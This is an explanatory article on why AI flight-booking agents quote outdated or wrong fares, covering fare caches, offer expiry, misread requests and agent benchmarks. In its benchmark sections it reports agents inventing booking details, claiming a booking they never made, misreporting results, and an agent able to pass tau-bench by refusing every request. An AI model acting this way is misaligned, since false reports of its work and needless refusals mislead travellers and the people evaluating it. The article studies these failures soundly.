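The recorded durations are also approximate and make the cache look more accurate than it is, because Agoda detects a change only when it fetches the price again. If it fetches a price at 13:00 and finds a different one at 13:31, it records a duration of 31 minutes, although the price may have changed at 13:02.

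Zhang and colleagues estimate the hit rate from the gap between identical searches. In their illustration, 80 percent of searches come within 120 minutes of the previous identical one, so keeping copies for 120 minutes gives a hit rate of about 80 percent. With the same two prices as before, accuracy at 120 minutes is 11/12, or about 92 percent, and multiplying the hit rate by the accuracy gives 0.73. A 30-minute limit would keep both prices accurate throughout, but if it cut the hit rate to 40 percent (an invented figure), the product would fall to 0.40. The seller would get far more bookings with the 120-minute limit, even though one booking attempt in twelve would fail.

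A seller that maximises bookings will accept some wrong prices, because it can avoid them only by showing fewer prices. A wrong price therefore isn't necessarily a malfunction. Zhang and colleagues say that most online agencies keep prices for 15 to 30 minutes and argue that this is not optimal. Agoda instead sets how long to keep prices separately for each of roughly 1,000 groups of searches, based mainly on the check-in date and whether the hotel is sold out. The company reports that the whole system, which also refreshes some prices before anyone asks for them, significantly increased bookings in live experiments.

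The model leaves out the harm a wrong price does to the customer. A failed booking attempt counts as zero bookings, the same as a search that showed no price. But a traveller who has been promised £560 may already have turned down another flight or asked for the week off. Agoda confirms the price with the hotel before it confirms the booking, so a customer who tries to buy learns of the change, but a traveller who only asks an agent for the price of a trip never reaches that step.

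### Copies of copies

A fare can pass through several caches on its way to an agent. In *Look-to-book and the end of the old travel tech architecture*, Burke, who works for the flight-data seller OAG, writes that comparison sites, online agencies, distribution networks and airlines each keep their own cache, and that these caches aren't coordinated. IATA calls this the "cache to cache to cache" problem.

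Suppose a fare passes through three caches, and each has a 95 percent chance of holding the same price as the level before it. If the errors are independent, the chance that the agent receives the current price is

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.857$$

or about 86 percent. The 95 percent is only an illustration, and real errors probably aren't independent, since a sudden fare rise can make all three copies wrong at once. If the errors always coincided, the answer would be 95 percent. If they never did, it would be 85 percent.

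When several systems each store a copy of a price, the price can also become older than any one system's time limit. Suppose each of the three systems deletes its copies 30 minutes after receiving them. A distribution network could pass on a copy that is 29 minutes old, the agency could keep it for another 29 minutes, and the comparison site could do the same. The traveller would then see a price that is 87 minutes old, although no system had kept its copy for more than 30 minutes. Passing on the time of the original quotation and counting from it would prevent this, but only if every system in the chain did so.

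### How agents add to the pressure

The look-to-book ratio is the number of searches made for each ticket sold. Sellers rely more heavily on caches as the ratio rises. Most available figures are rough estimates from companies that sell technology or data to the travel industry.

The most widely repeated figure, 20,000 searches per ticket, comes from multiplying three numbers. Sebastien Gibergues, a consultant who had spent 25 years at Amadeus, explained the calculation in March 2025 in PhocusWire's *You thought 20,000 search transactions for one ticket sold was bad*. A person runs perhaps 20 searches before buying a ticket. A comparison site turns each search into 100 requests to airlines and agencies. An online agency then adds at least 10 queries for each request it receives, to fill price calendars or test unusual combinations of flights. The product is 20 × 100 × 10 = 20,000. Gibergues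 then supposed that AI assistants would run a hundred or more searches a day for each user, while a person might run ten. That would push the number of searches per ticket beyond 200,000.

| Searches per ticket | Period | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 1990s | PhocusWire | Journalist's figure, no method given |
| 100 to 200 | By 2005 | Burke | OAG's rough estimate |
| 20,000 | 2024 | Gibergues in PhocusWire | Three assumed factors multiplied together |
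| Tens of thousands | 2025 | IATA | Estimate, no method given |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | Mid-2026 | Burke | OAG's rough estimate |
| 200,000 | Projected | Gibergues and Burke | Forecast |

Burke presents the similarity of these figures as a sign that the trend is real, because Amadeus and Sabre reached them separately. But the Amadeus figure comes from Gibergues, who wrote as an independent consultant. Gibergues also starts from 20 searches per ticket and Burke from 100 to 200, and they reach the same total because Gibergues assumes a larger multiplier for comparison sites. Burke warns readers not to take the numbers literally.

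The forecast has also slipped. Gibergues thought the ratio could pass 200,000 in 2025. More than a year later, Burke still put it at 10,000 to 20,000 and expected it to reach 200,000 in the future.

IATA published a white paper on the problem in October 2025. Its introductory page, *Look-to-Book* (2025), describes work with 14 airlines, 11 IT providers and 8 sellers, and nine proposals for managing search volume. The proposals include better caching strategies and new measures, such as the number of full offers an airline generates for each order. Burke quotes the white paper's finding that caching works best for standard filed fares and works poorly with dynamic pricing. Airlines are moving towards dynamic pricing just as agents are increasing the demand for caches.

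Kiruba Shankar, who founded an insurance technology company, wanted a single ticket and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search the Etihad Airways website. Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search* reported in June 2026 that the agent collected 881,076 fare options, covering every date in a month-long range and every stopover on four routes. One search can return many fares, so this figure is not the number of searches.

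Fares can also go out of date while a search this large is still running. An agent that collected 100 fares a second would need almost two and a half hours to gather 881,076. If it then ranked them all by price, it would be comparing prices from different times.

Some airlines charge for excess searches, which gives an agent's developer a reason to reuse old results instead of fetching new ones. Mat Orrego, who runs the travel technology company Cornerstone Information Systems, told PhocusWire that United had introduced a penalty for agencies that search more than they book through its newer sales channel. Skift also describes a theoretical model in which an agent's searches cost 35 to 65 dollars in infrastructure per booking, against a commission of 25 to 30 dollars. That search cost is not a measured figure, and Business Travel News points out that almost nobody has published a direct comparison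 of what human and AI searches cost.

### What a 95 percent accurate cache means for the cheapest fare

In response, Sabre launched a more selective cache in February 2026. For each query, an algorithm predicts whether a stored result is still valid or the system should check with the airline. Burke reports Sabre's own figures of 95 percent agreement between cached results and live offers, replies in under half a second, and look-to-book ratios up to 28 percent lower. In its announcement, carried by Travelbiz, Sabre also claims fewer failed bookings and quotes a pilot customer, the travel search company Wego, which reports better speed and accuracy. Wego helped develop the product, so its praise isn't independent evidence.

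Burke also says that the product is new, so the figures probably describe early deployments, and that it appears not to cover fares on airlines' own websites, where dynamic and personalised prices are most common. OAG is promoting a different approach, in which early searches return only a rough price range, so Burke has some incentive to point out the limits of caching.

Even if the 95 percent is right, it describes the average result, and an agent doesn't pick an average result. It often picks the cheapest. An old copy that shows too low a price moves up the list, while one that shows too high a price moves down, where nobody looks at it. Suppose a search returns 20 offers at nearly the same price. Each has a 2.5 percent chance of showing an outdated price that is too low, and a 2.5 percent chance of showing one that is too high. The cache is 95 percent accurate, but the chance that at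 least one offer is too low is

$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 0.40$$

In about 40 percent of searches, the offer at the top of the list would show a price that is no longer available. The true figure is probably lower, because real fares are usually further apart and errors tend to cluster. But an agent told to find the cheapest flight will encounter wrong prices more often than the cache's accuracy suggests. A person who sorts by price has the same problem, but sees the new price before paying.

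### Cached searches and expiring offers

Some services disclose which of their prices are stored. Before it closed its self-service portal, Amadeus labelled two of its searches as returning cached prices, which came from a collection it rebuilt daily. One search listed destinations from a given airport by price, and the other found the cheapest dates for a route. In its guide, Amadeus told developers to switch to the live flight search once the customer had chosen a destination or date.

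An agent could easily miss that instruction. The cheapest-dates search looks ideal for a traveller who asks, "Which week in April is cheapest for San Jose?" In the guide's sample of a cached reply, each result has a price, its dates and links to further searches, but no time at which the price was valid, so a model that reads only the reply can't distinguish it from a live price. The cached data also covered only popular routes and dates, based on past searches and bookings. A query for an unusual route such as Birmingham to San Jose might well have returned nothing, even though the live search could have found flights.

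According to Duffel's *Offers*, an offer typically expires within 30 minutes, and its `expires_at` field gives the exact time. The period varies by airline, according to Duffel's *What happens when an offer expires*.

An offer's deadline is the latest time the agent can turn it into an order, but the offer can change or disappear before then. Duffel's list of offers is not fully up to date, so the total price may have changed when the agent fetches the offer again. Even the refreshed offer may be gone by the time the agent tries to book it, because another customer can take the last seat first.

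| State of the offer | What the agent sees if it checks | What the traveller hears if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Past its deadline | An error on booking | A price from an offer nobody can book |
| Still within its deadline, but dearer | A new total | The old total |
| Still within its deadline, but sold out | An error saying it is no longer available | That seats are available |

Developers can test for these cases too. Besides its route with no flights, Duffel's test system has one from Gatwick to Heathrow whose offers are always unavailable by the time the program checks them, and one from Heathrow to Stansted whose price always changes. These routes are artificial because a test on a real route would depend on what the airline happened to do that day. An agent tested only on routes where nothing changes may first encounter a price change while booking for a real customer.

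An agent can also turn an explicit error into a silent failure. When an airline refuses an order because the price has changed, Duffel now returns a specific code, `price_changed`. Duffel's *A new order creation error code* explains that the program may be able to fetch the new total and try again without a new search. If the developer automates both steps, an agent that quoted the traveller £560 could receive the error, fetch a total of £640 and book at that price. The traveller would learn of the increase only from the card statement, even though Duffel had reported it correctly to the agent.

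### Results that stay in the conversation

The agent itself can introduce an old price by reusing the results of an earlier search. Those results stay in the text of the conversation, so when the traveller asks another question, the language model can answer from them instead of calling the search tool again. Unless the developer adds the time to each message, the text doesn't show whether a result is three seconds or three days old.

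Suppose the traveller searches on Monday morning, sees five flights, closes the app and returns that evening. If they say "Book the second one", the agent sends an expired offer to the booking service, which returns an error. But if they ask "How much would the second one be for both of us?", the model can double the morning's fare and confidently give a wrong answer of £1,120 without contacting the service, so no error appears.

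Comparing fares that were looked up at different times is riskier still. If the agent looked up flights from Birmingham on Monday and from Heathrow on Thursday, it can compare the two sets of prices by rereading the conversation, without searching again. Birmingham may then look cheaper only because the agent checked its prices before a fare rise.

Ordinary booking software has this problem too. In July 2026 Travelport changed its booking tool to check whether the existing itinerary has expired when a user starts a new search or starts over. Travelport's *2026 Release Notes* (2026) describe this as a way to reduce some "Something went wrong" messages. The expired itinerary at least produced a visible error there, but a language model that finds an old itinerary in its conversation may describe it without reporting an error.

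Instructions in a tool's description can help. Glama's *duffel_get_offer*, a directory entry for a tool that gives agents access to Duffel, tells the model to fetch the offer again immediately before booking. This updates the price before purchase, but a traveller comparing flights can make decisions based on old prices long before then.

### Can models tell when to search again?

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether language models account for the passage of time when deciding whether to use a tool. Their dataset, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios in which information changes at different speeds. Airline baggage rules change slowly, flight and hotel search results at a medium pace, and stock prices within seconds. For each scenario, the researchers wrote four sample conversations by hand and had GPT-4o produce more in the same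 style. A second model and then human reviewers removed the poor ones, leaving 1,864 dialogues.

Every dialogue ends with a question that the model could answer either from an earlier tool result or by calling a tool again. In some, the user repeats a question or asks the model to compare two earlier results. In others, the user asks whether an earlier action is still in effect, for example "Am I successfully booked on the flight?"

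Cheng and colleagues then made three versions of each dialogue, identical except for the time that passed before the last message. The gaps depended on how quickly the information changes:

| Type of scenario | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, such as baggage rules | About 3 minutes | About 3 days | About 3 months |
| Medium, such as flight booking | About 3 minutes | About 3 hours | About 3 days |
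| Fast, such as stock prices | About 3 seconds | About 3 minutes | About 3 hours |

At least five people judged each of the resulting 5,592 cases. They chose between answering directly and calling a tool, and could mark either choice as uncertain. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the average judgement was clear. Agreement between the judges was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

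The score is a normalised alignment rate, the average of two percentages:

$$\text{NAR} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{tool calls where people wanted one}}{\text{all such cases}} + \frac{\text{direct answers where people wanted one}}{\text{all such cases}}\right)$$

A model that always calls a tool gets 100 percent on the first part and 0 on the second, for an average of 50. A model that never calls one also gets 50, as does one that chooses at random. A score of 65 could mean that the model searched again in 60 percent of the cases that needed it and rightly answered without searching in 70 percent of the others.

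None of the 18 models tested scored above 65 percent, even with a timestamp on every message. Without timestamps, the models had no way to know how much time had passed, and the best score was just above 55 percent. Timestamps noticeably helped OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models. But with timestamps, most models called tools more often in general, including when people thought it unnecessary, without getting much better at judging when a call was needed.

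When the researchers stated the elapsed time directly, as in "2 minutes passed", most models did no better, and the rest improved by at most 4 percentage points, so the difficulty wasn't arithmetic. Models called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the researchers compared cases with similar time gaps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models may use the number of messages to estimate how much time has passed. That would mislead a booking agent, because a traveller can send fifteen messages in ten minutes, or two messages a week apart.

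Extended reasoning helped little or not at all in the Qwen3 models. The models mostly didn't consider time. Their reasoning text contained timestamps in fewer than 4 percent of cases, and words such as "time", "date" or "hour" in only 9 to 16 percent. Sometimes the models acted against their own conclusions. In the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 61 percent of the unnecessary tool calls came after reasoning that had settled on a direct answer. In the three largest models, that share was below 8 percent.

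A general reminder in the prompt to be aware of the time elapsed changed almost nothing. A longer prompt with worked examples, such as a houseplant whose soil cannot dry out in five minutes but will in four days, substantially improved advanced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but had little or no effect on most others.

Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues trained five open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, to prefer the response that people had chosen, giving more weight to clear cases. After training on 50 scenarios, all five models improved greatly on the other 26. The training scenarios included flight booking but not hotel availability and prices, which appeared only in the test, so the models seem to have learned something more general than a list of which facts change quickly.

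### What TicToc means for flight searches

A low score can result from unnecessary searches, which waste money, as well as from missing ones, which leave the traveller with an old price. Without timestamps, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B called tools in nearly every case, so a booking agent built on either model would rarely reuse an old fare. The OpenAI and Qwen models mostly avoided calling tools, which is more dangerous for the traveller but cheaper for a developer who pays for searches.

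The study's gaps between messages also skip the point when Duffel's offers usually expire, after about half an hour. In the medium-speed scenarios, the short gap lasted 1 to 6 minutes and the next one 1 to 6 hours. The study therefore doesn't test a traveller who asks their partner about the dates and comes back 40 minutes later, which is perhaps the most ordinary way for an offer to expire.

TicToc also measures agreement with human judgements, which can be wrong about fares. A judge who thinks a three-minute-old fare is safe to quote will often be right, but can't know whether the last seat has just been sold. For a booking, the service's deadline is a better guide than intuition, and ordinary code can compare it with the clock. Human judgements are more useful for questions without a deadline, such as whether a flight is still the cheapest.

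Only 40 of the 1,864 dialogues concern flight booking, and Cheng and colleagues report no separate score for them. Models did only marginally better in the medium-speed group than in the others. The tested models, which include GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen3, are well behind those on sale in December 2026. Newer ones may score higher, particularly if their developers have trained them on this kind of decision. But the underlying cause is still that a model has no information about elapsed time unless the surrounding software supplies it.

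### Standing instructions to buy

Old prices cause a different problem when the traveller isn't there. In Burke's example, a user tells an agent to watch for a deal under 600 euros, and the agent searches around the clock until it finds one. Suppose the Birmingham traveller goes further and tells the agent to buy as soon as the fare drops below £600.

Every check is another chance to meet a wrong price. If the agent checks once an hour for a week, it makes 168 checks. Suppose the real fare stays at £640 all week, and each check has a 1 percent chance of returning an old price below £600. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

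$$1 - 0.99^{168} \approx 0.82$$

Several checks in a row may return the same stored copy, so errors would cluster and the chance of a false alarm would be lower than if each check were independent. But a cache that is accurate enough for someone who searches twice can still produce a false alarm for an agent that checks continuously.

The false alarm does no harm if the agent requests the current price, applies the £600 limit again and goes back to waiting. If it applies the limit only to the search results, the traveller, who isn't watching, can end up paying more than £600. The agent finds a £590 fare, starts the purchase, receives an updated price of £640 and pays it, because the £590 fare has already triggered the instruction to buy.

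Caches can also hide a bargain. If the fare falls to £580 for two hours while the seller's copy still shows £640, the agent misses the lower fare. No booking fails and no message arrives, so neither the traveller nor the developer has reason to investigate. Searching more often doesn't necessarily help. The collection behind Amadeus's cheapest-dates search, for example, is rebuilt once a day, so an agent that checked it every half hour would make 48 requests a day and receive about one new set of prices.

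The instruction can also go out of date. A traveller might set it in December, buy tickets from a travel agent in January and forget to cancel the instruction. In February the fare drops to £590, and this time the price is real and the seats are available. The automated agent correctly follows the instruction and buys the trip again, which is one of several ways duplicate orders happen.

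## How does an agent search for the wrong trip, and how often?

The failures described so far can all happen to an agent that has understood the traveller. Misunderstanding the traveller is a separate problem, and the Birmingham request leaves plenty of room for it. Four of its phrases have at least two readings each:

| Phrase | What the traveller meant | Another valid reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Birmingham" | BHX, in England | BHM, in Alabama |
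| "San Jose" | SJC, in California | SJO, in Costa Rica |
| "3/4" | 3 April | 4 March |
| "under 600" | 600 each | 600 for both, so 300 each |

An agent can combine these in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways, and only one is right. Amadeus's specification would have accepted all 16 queries, because each code has three capital letters, both dates are still in the future in December 2026, and the price limit is a whole number. Some of the 15 wrong queries might find no flights, but an empty list isn't an error either.

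Sixteen is too low because it leaves out three other choices. "The Sunday after" could mean the day after departure or the Sunday a week later. The 600 could be pounds or dollars. The agent also has to turn "non-stop if possible" into either a strict filter or no filter. Each choice doubles the total, which brings it to 128.

The readings aren't independent, though, because an agent that assumes its user is American will probably get the departure city, the dates and the currency all wrong. It then interprets the request as a trip for a couple from Alabama who leave for California on Thursday 4 March and return on Sunday 7 March, with a budget of less than 600 dollars. That looks like an ordinary long weekend, so checking whether the trip is plausible wouldn't expose the mistake. An agent that knows the traveller lives in England can settle all three points at once, but it still has to work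 out which San Jose they mean and whether the 600 covers one ticket or two.

### Granada and Grenada

Human agents also book the wrong place. Edward Gamson wanted to visit Granada in Spain with his partner and booked by phone with British Airways, but the tickets took them to Grenada, an island in the Caribbean, according to The Week's *Man buys ticket to Granada, ends up in Grenada, sues*. The couple said in their lawsuit that the electronic ticket referred to "Grenada" without a country, an airport code or a flight duration, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Couple sues British Airways over Grenada-Granada holiday mix-up*. They flew from Washington to London and boarded the connecting flight. They then saw on the in-flight map that the plane was heading west, according to The Independent's *The flight where check-in turned into cock-up*, and some nine hours later they were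 4,000 miles from Granada.

Granada and Grenada differ by one letter, and both have an airport (GRX in Spain, GND in the Caribbean), so the reservation system had no invalid destination to reject. The itinerary did contain a clue, because the couple were flying back to America from Lisbon. In an interview quoted in The Times of Israel's *Tomayto tomahto*, Gamson asked why anyone doing that would want to go to the Caribbean first. He also said he had made it clear to the booking agent that he meant Spain.

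British Airways refused to refund the tickets, which had cost $4,508. It offered the couple $376 each and 50,000 air miles, and they sued for $34,000. The Washington Times (2014) reported that a US judge had rejected the airline's attempt to strike out part of the claim, which was then heading for a full hearing. Most of these details come from the couple, and British Airways was contesting the claim.

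An agent that reads typed text is less likely than a clerk to confuse two names that sound alike, although a voice agent could. But an agent can repeat the same mistake more consistently, since a clerk who mishears one caller will probably hear the next one correctly. If a program always takes the first match from a place lookup, then when that match is wrong, it will send every traveller who types the same word to the same wrong airport.

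### Dates, clocks and overnight flights

An agent needs today's date where the traveller is to work out a relative date such as "tomorrow". Suppose someone in California types "find me a flight home tomorrow" at 6 pm on 3 April. It is already 1 am on 4 April on a server set to universal time. An agent that counts from the server's clock will search for flights on 5 April, a day late.

The return date in the Birmingham request has a similar problem. Amadeus and Duffel both search by departure date, but a flight that leaves California on Sunday 11 April will almost always land in England on Monday. If "back the Sunday after" meant being home on Sunday, the agent should have searched for Saturday 10 April.

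Airlines also give departure and arrival times in each airport's local time. A flight that leaves San Jose at 16:00 and lands in Birmingham at 10:30 the next day seems to take 18.5 hours, but it takes 10.5 because Birmingham is eight hours ahead. In the other direction, a 20-hour journey seems to take 12. If the traveller had ruled out journeys longer than 14 hours, an agent that simply subtracted the times would wrongly reject the first journey and accept the second.

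An agent can also understand a time limit and still fail to apply it. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) recorded an example with Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, released that January. They asked it to use FlightAware to find United or American flights from London to New York that arrived between 8 and 11 pm, but it failed to set the site's time slider correctly. On a car website, it searched for model years 2001 to 2012 instead of 2004 to 2012. In both cases the site could show a normal list of results, some of which might meet the requested condition.

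These mistakes were typical of Operator. Xue and colleagues gave six agents 300 tasks on 136 live websites and had people grade the results. Operator did best, completing 61.3 percent of the tasks, and 57.7 percent of its errors involved filters or sorting. Such errors therefore affected roughly 22 percent of all its tasks. Operator is now far out of date, and newer agents may handle sliders much better.

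### People, money and preferences

"Two of us" probably means two adults, but it could mean a parent and a toddler. Airlines generally let a child sit on an adult's lap if the child is under two on the day of the flight. A child who turns two between 3 and 11 April may therefore need a seat on the way home but not on the way out, and a search with one passenger count for the whole trip can't account for that. An agent that copies a child's age from last year's booking is also likely to enter an age that is one year too low.

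Searching in the wrong currency can hide flights from a traveller while the results still look normal. Suppose the traveller sets a limit of 600 pounds, but the agent searches with a limit of 600 dollars. If a pound is worth 1.30 dollars, that limit is about 460 pounds, so the search would leave out every fare between about 460 and 600 pounds.

Travellers also mix firm limits with preferences. An agent can treat "non-stop if possible" as a requirement or ignore it, and it can treat a firm limit such as "under 600" as a preference. Some travellers would like to hear about a fare just over their budget, but an agent that buys it without asking has overspent.

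Even a condition that the agent understood at first can disappear later. A language model writes each tool call afresh, so it has to carry every condition over from the conversation each time. Suppose the traveller sets six conditions, then changes the dates several times, so that the agent runs five searches. If the model carries over each condition correctly 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all thirty come through is

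$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$$

In about a quarter of such conversations, at least one search would break a condition that the traveller had stated and the agent had earlier interpreted correctly.

Finally, an agent may assume a detail that the customer didn't give. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a results page from a company that passes requests on to many models, describes an extreme case. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, began an airline task by trying to change a booking. It used a reservation number that the customer had never given and a passenger who wasn't in the data, John Doe, born on 1 January 1990. The schema accepted these values because they had the right format. In a flight search, an invented value is more likely to be reasonable, such as economy class or a morning departure, so the traveller may not notice it.

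### Testing agents on simulated trips

*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, June 2026), a test from researchers at the bank Capital One, measures how often language models put the right values into the right tool calls. Each of its 525 customer scenarios involves one or more of eleven services, including flights, hotels, restaurants and vehicle rental. One language model plays a customer with a written goal, and the model under test plays the assistant. Human annotators wrote the tool calls that each goal requires, and a program compares the assistant's calls with theirs. The flight part has 25 scenarios, 128 airports and 1,594 invented flights.

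Parameter accuracy across the twelve models ranged from 51.6 to 77.6 percent over all services, and from 54.0 to 76.9 percent on flights. Recall, the share of the annotators' values that a model reproduced, was higher and reached 92.5 percent on flights. But a traveller needs all the values to be right. If a trip involves eight values, each with an independent 92 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all eight are correct is

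$$0.92^8 \approx 0.51$$

A run passes the test only if the assistant makes every call the annotators made, with every value they used, and receives the same outputs. Each model attempted each scenario three times. The table gives the results for six models on flights, in percent.

| Model | Values reproduced (recall) | Passed at least once in three tries | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.1 | 48 | 44 |
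| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.5 | 60 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.0 | 72 | 24 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.2 | 80 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.5 | 32 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 73.2 | 32 | 4 |

Across all services, Gemma 4 31B did best on both measures, passing 61.3 percent of scenarios at least once and 41.1 percent every time.

### Once in three tries, or all three

Researchers call the two measures in the table pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent has succeeded in c of n test runs on a task, the estimates are

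$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose an agent handles the Birmingham request correctly in four of five test runs. There are ten ways to choose three of those runs. Four of the ten contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40 percent. All ten contain at least one success, so pass@3 is 100 percent.

A test then averages these figures over many tasks. An agent that always succeeds on eight tasks in ten and always fails on the other two has an average success rate and a pass^3 of 80 percent. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time on every task has the same average, but its pass^3 is 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

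A traveller normally gets one run, and its chance of success lies between the rate of passing all three tries and the rate of passing at least one. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 11 of the 25 flight scenarios in all three tries and one more in one or two of them, so it passed 34 or 35 of its 75 runs, or about 46 percent. GPT-OSS-120B passed 6 scenarios in all three tries and 14 more in one or two, so it passed between 43 and 61 percent of its runs. GPT-OSS-120B may therefore have been more likely to succeed on a first try, but a developer would find it harder to test because the same request could work once and fail the next time with nothing changed.

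The pass rule can be too strict, so these pass rates don't give the share of trips that would have been wrong. GPT-5.4 reproduced 88 percent of the expected tool outputs on flights, more than any other model, but passed at least once in only 32 percent of the scenarios. Many of the values it sent to the tool must have differed from the annotators' without changing what the tool returned. Some of those differences were probably harmless, but others may have been real errors that the tool's output didn't reveal.

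The rule can also be too lenient, because it checks that all the expected calls are present but doesn't penalise extra ones. An assistant that booked a flight to the wrong city and then booked the right one would still pass.

Winata and colleagues ran the GPT-5.4 models with low reasoning effort and the GPT-OSS models with high effort, so the table isn't a fair ranking. All the models are also older than the best ones available in December 2026.

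### Scores on airline customer service

The other main source of airline scores is a family of tests that began with τ-bench, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor. The airline part has 50 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A simulated customer asks for a booking, change, cancellation or refund, and the agent has to follow the airline's written policy.

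After the conversation, a program compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced. This catches a wrong or extra booking that T1-Bench would miss. The program also checks that certain strings, such as a refund amount, appear in the agent's messages. In one run that OpenRouter describes, GPT-4o-mini correctly moved five reservations to economy class but then told the customer they had saved $14,965 instead of $23,553, so it failed the task.

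As of 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 had the best airline score on OpenRouter's page, at 80.0 percent, followed by Qwen3.5 397B at 79.5 percent. The top 23 entries were within 3.3 points of each other, and many of them vary by 2 or 3 points between runs, so their order means little. OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare the companies that host the models and chose it partly because even weak models score fairly well.

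An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. If the policy forbids a cancellation, for example, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that refuses every request would pass. Some failures come from breaking the policy rather than misreading the customer. The failure rate therefore doesn't show that a leading agent books the wrong trip one time in five.

Some of the original tasks were faulty too. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a page for τ-bench's airline tasks, lists only 26 of the 50. The Princeton researchers removed the rest for reasons that include wrong answer keys, vague task descriptions and dates that had already passed. On the cleaned set, the best agent scores 83.1 percent. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* also scores how consistent each agent's outcomes are when it repeats a task. The best agent gets 0.77, while another gets only 0.50, even though its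 accuracy of 78.5 percent is less than five points lower.

The effect of repetition is clearer in smaller models. In *FAMA*, Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran open models five times on each τ-bench airline task. Qwen2.5-72B, using ordinary function calls, had an average success rate of 15.2 percent but completed only one of the 50 tasks (2 percent) in all five runs. The drop was smaller for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model prompted to write out its reasoning between actions. It averaged 32 percent and completed 26 percent of the tasks in all five runs. The faulty tasks probably lower all of these figures, but they don't explain why a model succeeds at a task on one run and fails on the next.

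Errors by the simulated customer may also cause some failures. Barres and colleagues report that the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks had an error rate of 40 percent and a critical error rate of 12 percent. In their new telecom tasks, where software constrains what the customer can do, the rates were 16 and 6 percent. The airline tasks, like the retail ones, give the customer no tools, so a similar error rate there is plausible. OpenRouter warns that its simulated customer can end a conversation too early or reveal its hidden instructions.

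### Reaching the payment page

Bain, a consulting firm, tested agents on real travel websites in 2026. It tried to book with several major European and North American airlines and two large online agencies, using browser agents, links generated by a language model, and the agencies' own plug-ins. Bain counted an attempt as a success if the tool reached the payment page. No tool did this reliably, although attempts through the online agencies went better than those on the airlines' sites.

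Browser agents regularly got stuck on date pickers and fare selectors. They repeated the same steps for 10 to 20 minutes, then gave up and sent the user to an agency or a price-comparison site. Security checks and expired sessions also interrupted many attempts.

Most of these failures are visible because the traveller has no booking and knows it. Bain's definition of success doesn't exclude silent failures, so an agent that wrongly chose 4 March in the date picker would have passed if it reached the payment page. If the agent doesn't transfer every detail during the handover to another site, that site may also fill the gaps with its own defaults, such as one adult or a different currency.

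### When another model grades the agent

Checking every conversation by hand is slow, so developers often use a second language model to grade the agent. Winata and colleagues did this alongside their exact comparison. They gave the judge model the whole conversation, including the tool calls, and had it rate how helpful and coherent the conversation was from 1 to 5.

In one scenario, the customer wanted to fly from Washington to Colorado Springs, book a hotel, look up attractions and rent a car. GPT-5.4-nano took "Washington" to mean the state. It searched from cities such as Spokane and Tacoma, even after the customer objected, "I said Washington, not Seattle!", and found no flights. On the 22nd of 25 turns it entered "Washington", found five flights and booked one. It ran out of turns before it reached the hotel, the attractions or the car. The judge gave it 4.67 out of 5, although it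 had completed only 2 of the 13 required calls.

The same model did worse in another run, with a customer who wanted to fly from Panama City to St. Louis. The model found the right flight and said it was booking it, but never called the booking tool. The customer thanked the model and left without a ticket, and the judge gave the conversation a perfect 5.

High ratings were common. GPT-5.4 averaged 5.00 for both helpfulness and coherence on the flight scenarios, although it passed only 32 percent of them at least once in three tries. The pass rule is strict, so some of the high ratings may be deserved. Six people also rated 60 of the conversations, and the rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.46 for coherence, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship. Winata and colleagues consider this high enough to use the judge in place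 of human raters. The judge's ratings may be good enough for comparing how pleasant two assistants are to talk to, but a high rating is weak evidence that a particular customer has a booked flight.

An automatic judge that relies on the agent's own summary can also be misled by details the agent invented. Xue and colleagues found that this happened often in WebVoyager, an older test of browser agents. In their own tests, the agent Browser Use listed cars for sale "near Kentwood", in Michigan, that were actually in Wisconsin and California. It had repeated the condition from the request, much as a booking agent might call a flight non-stop because the traveller had asked for a non-stop flight.

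Xue and colleagues built a judge that looks at screenshots and ignores the agent's final answer, and it agreed with people about 85 percent of the time. But it is instructed to count an empty result as a success if the agent took the right steps. That is fair when no flights match the search, but the same rule would also pass an empty result caused by a failure that went unreported.

### What the tests leave out

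The tools in T1-Bench and τ²-Bench are programs that the researchers wrote to run on fixed data. The tools and their filters work as documented, and fares don't expire while the agent is talking. The undocumented behaviour that Li and colleagues found in real services can't appear in these tests. An agent could score 100 percent on either one and still present connecting flights as non-stop when a real service ignores the non-stop filter.

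Invented data can also make a mistake easier to notice. In the Washington run, the agent's wrong searches came back empty because the test had only 1,594 flights across all its airports and dates. A real service would normally find flights from Seattle to Colorado Springs, so the agent would have had a list of valid flights from the wrong side of the country and no sign of a mistake. The customer in the test was also watching and objected. A traveller who has told an agent to book on its own might not do either.

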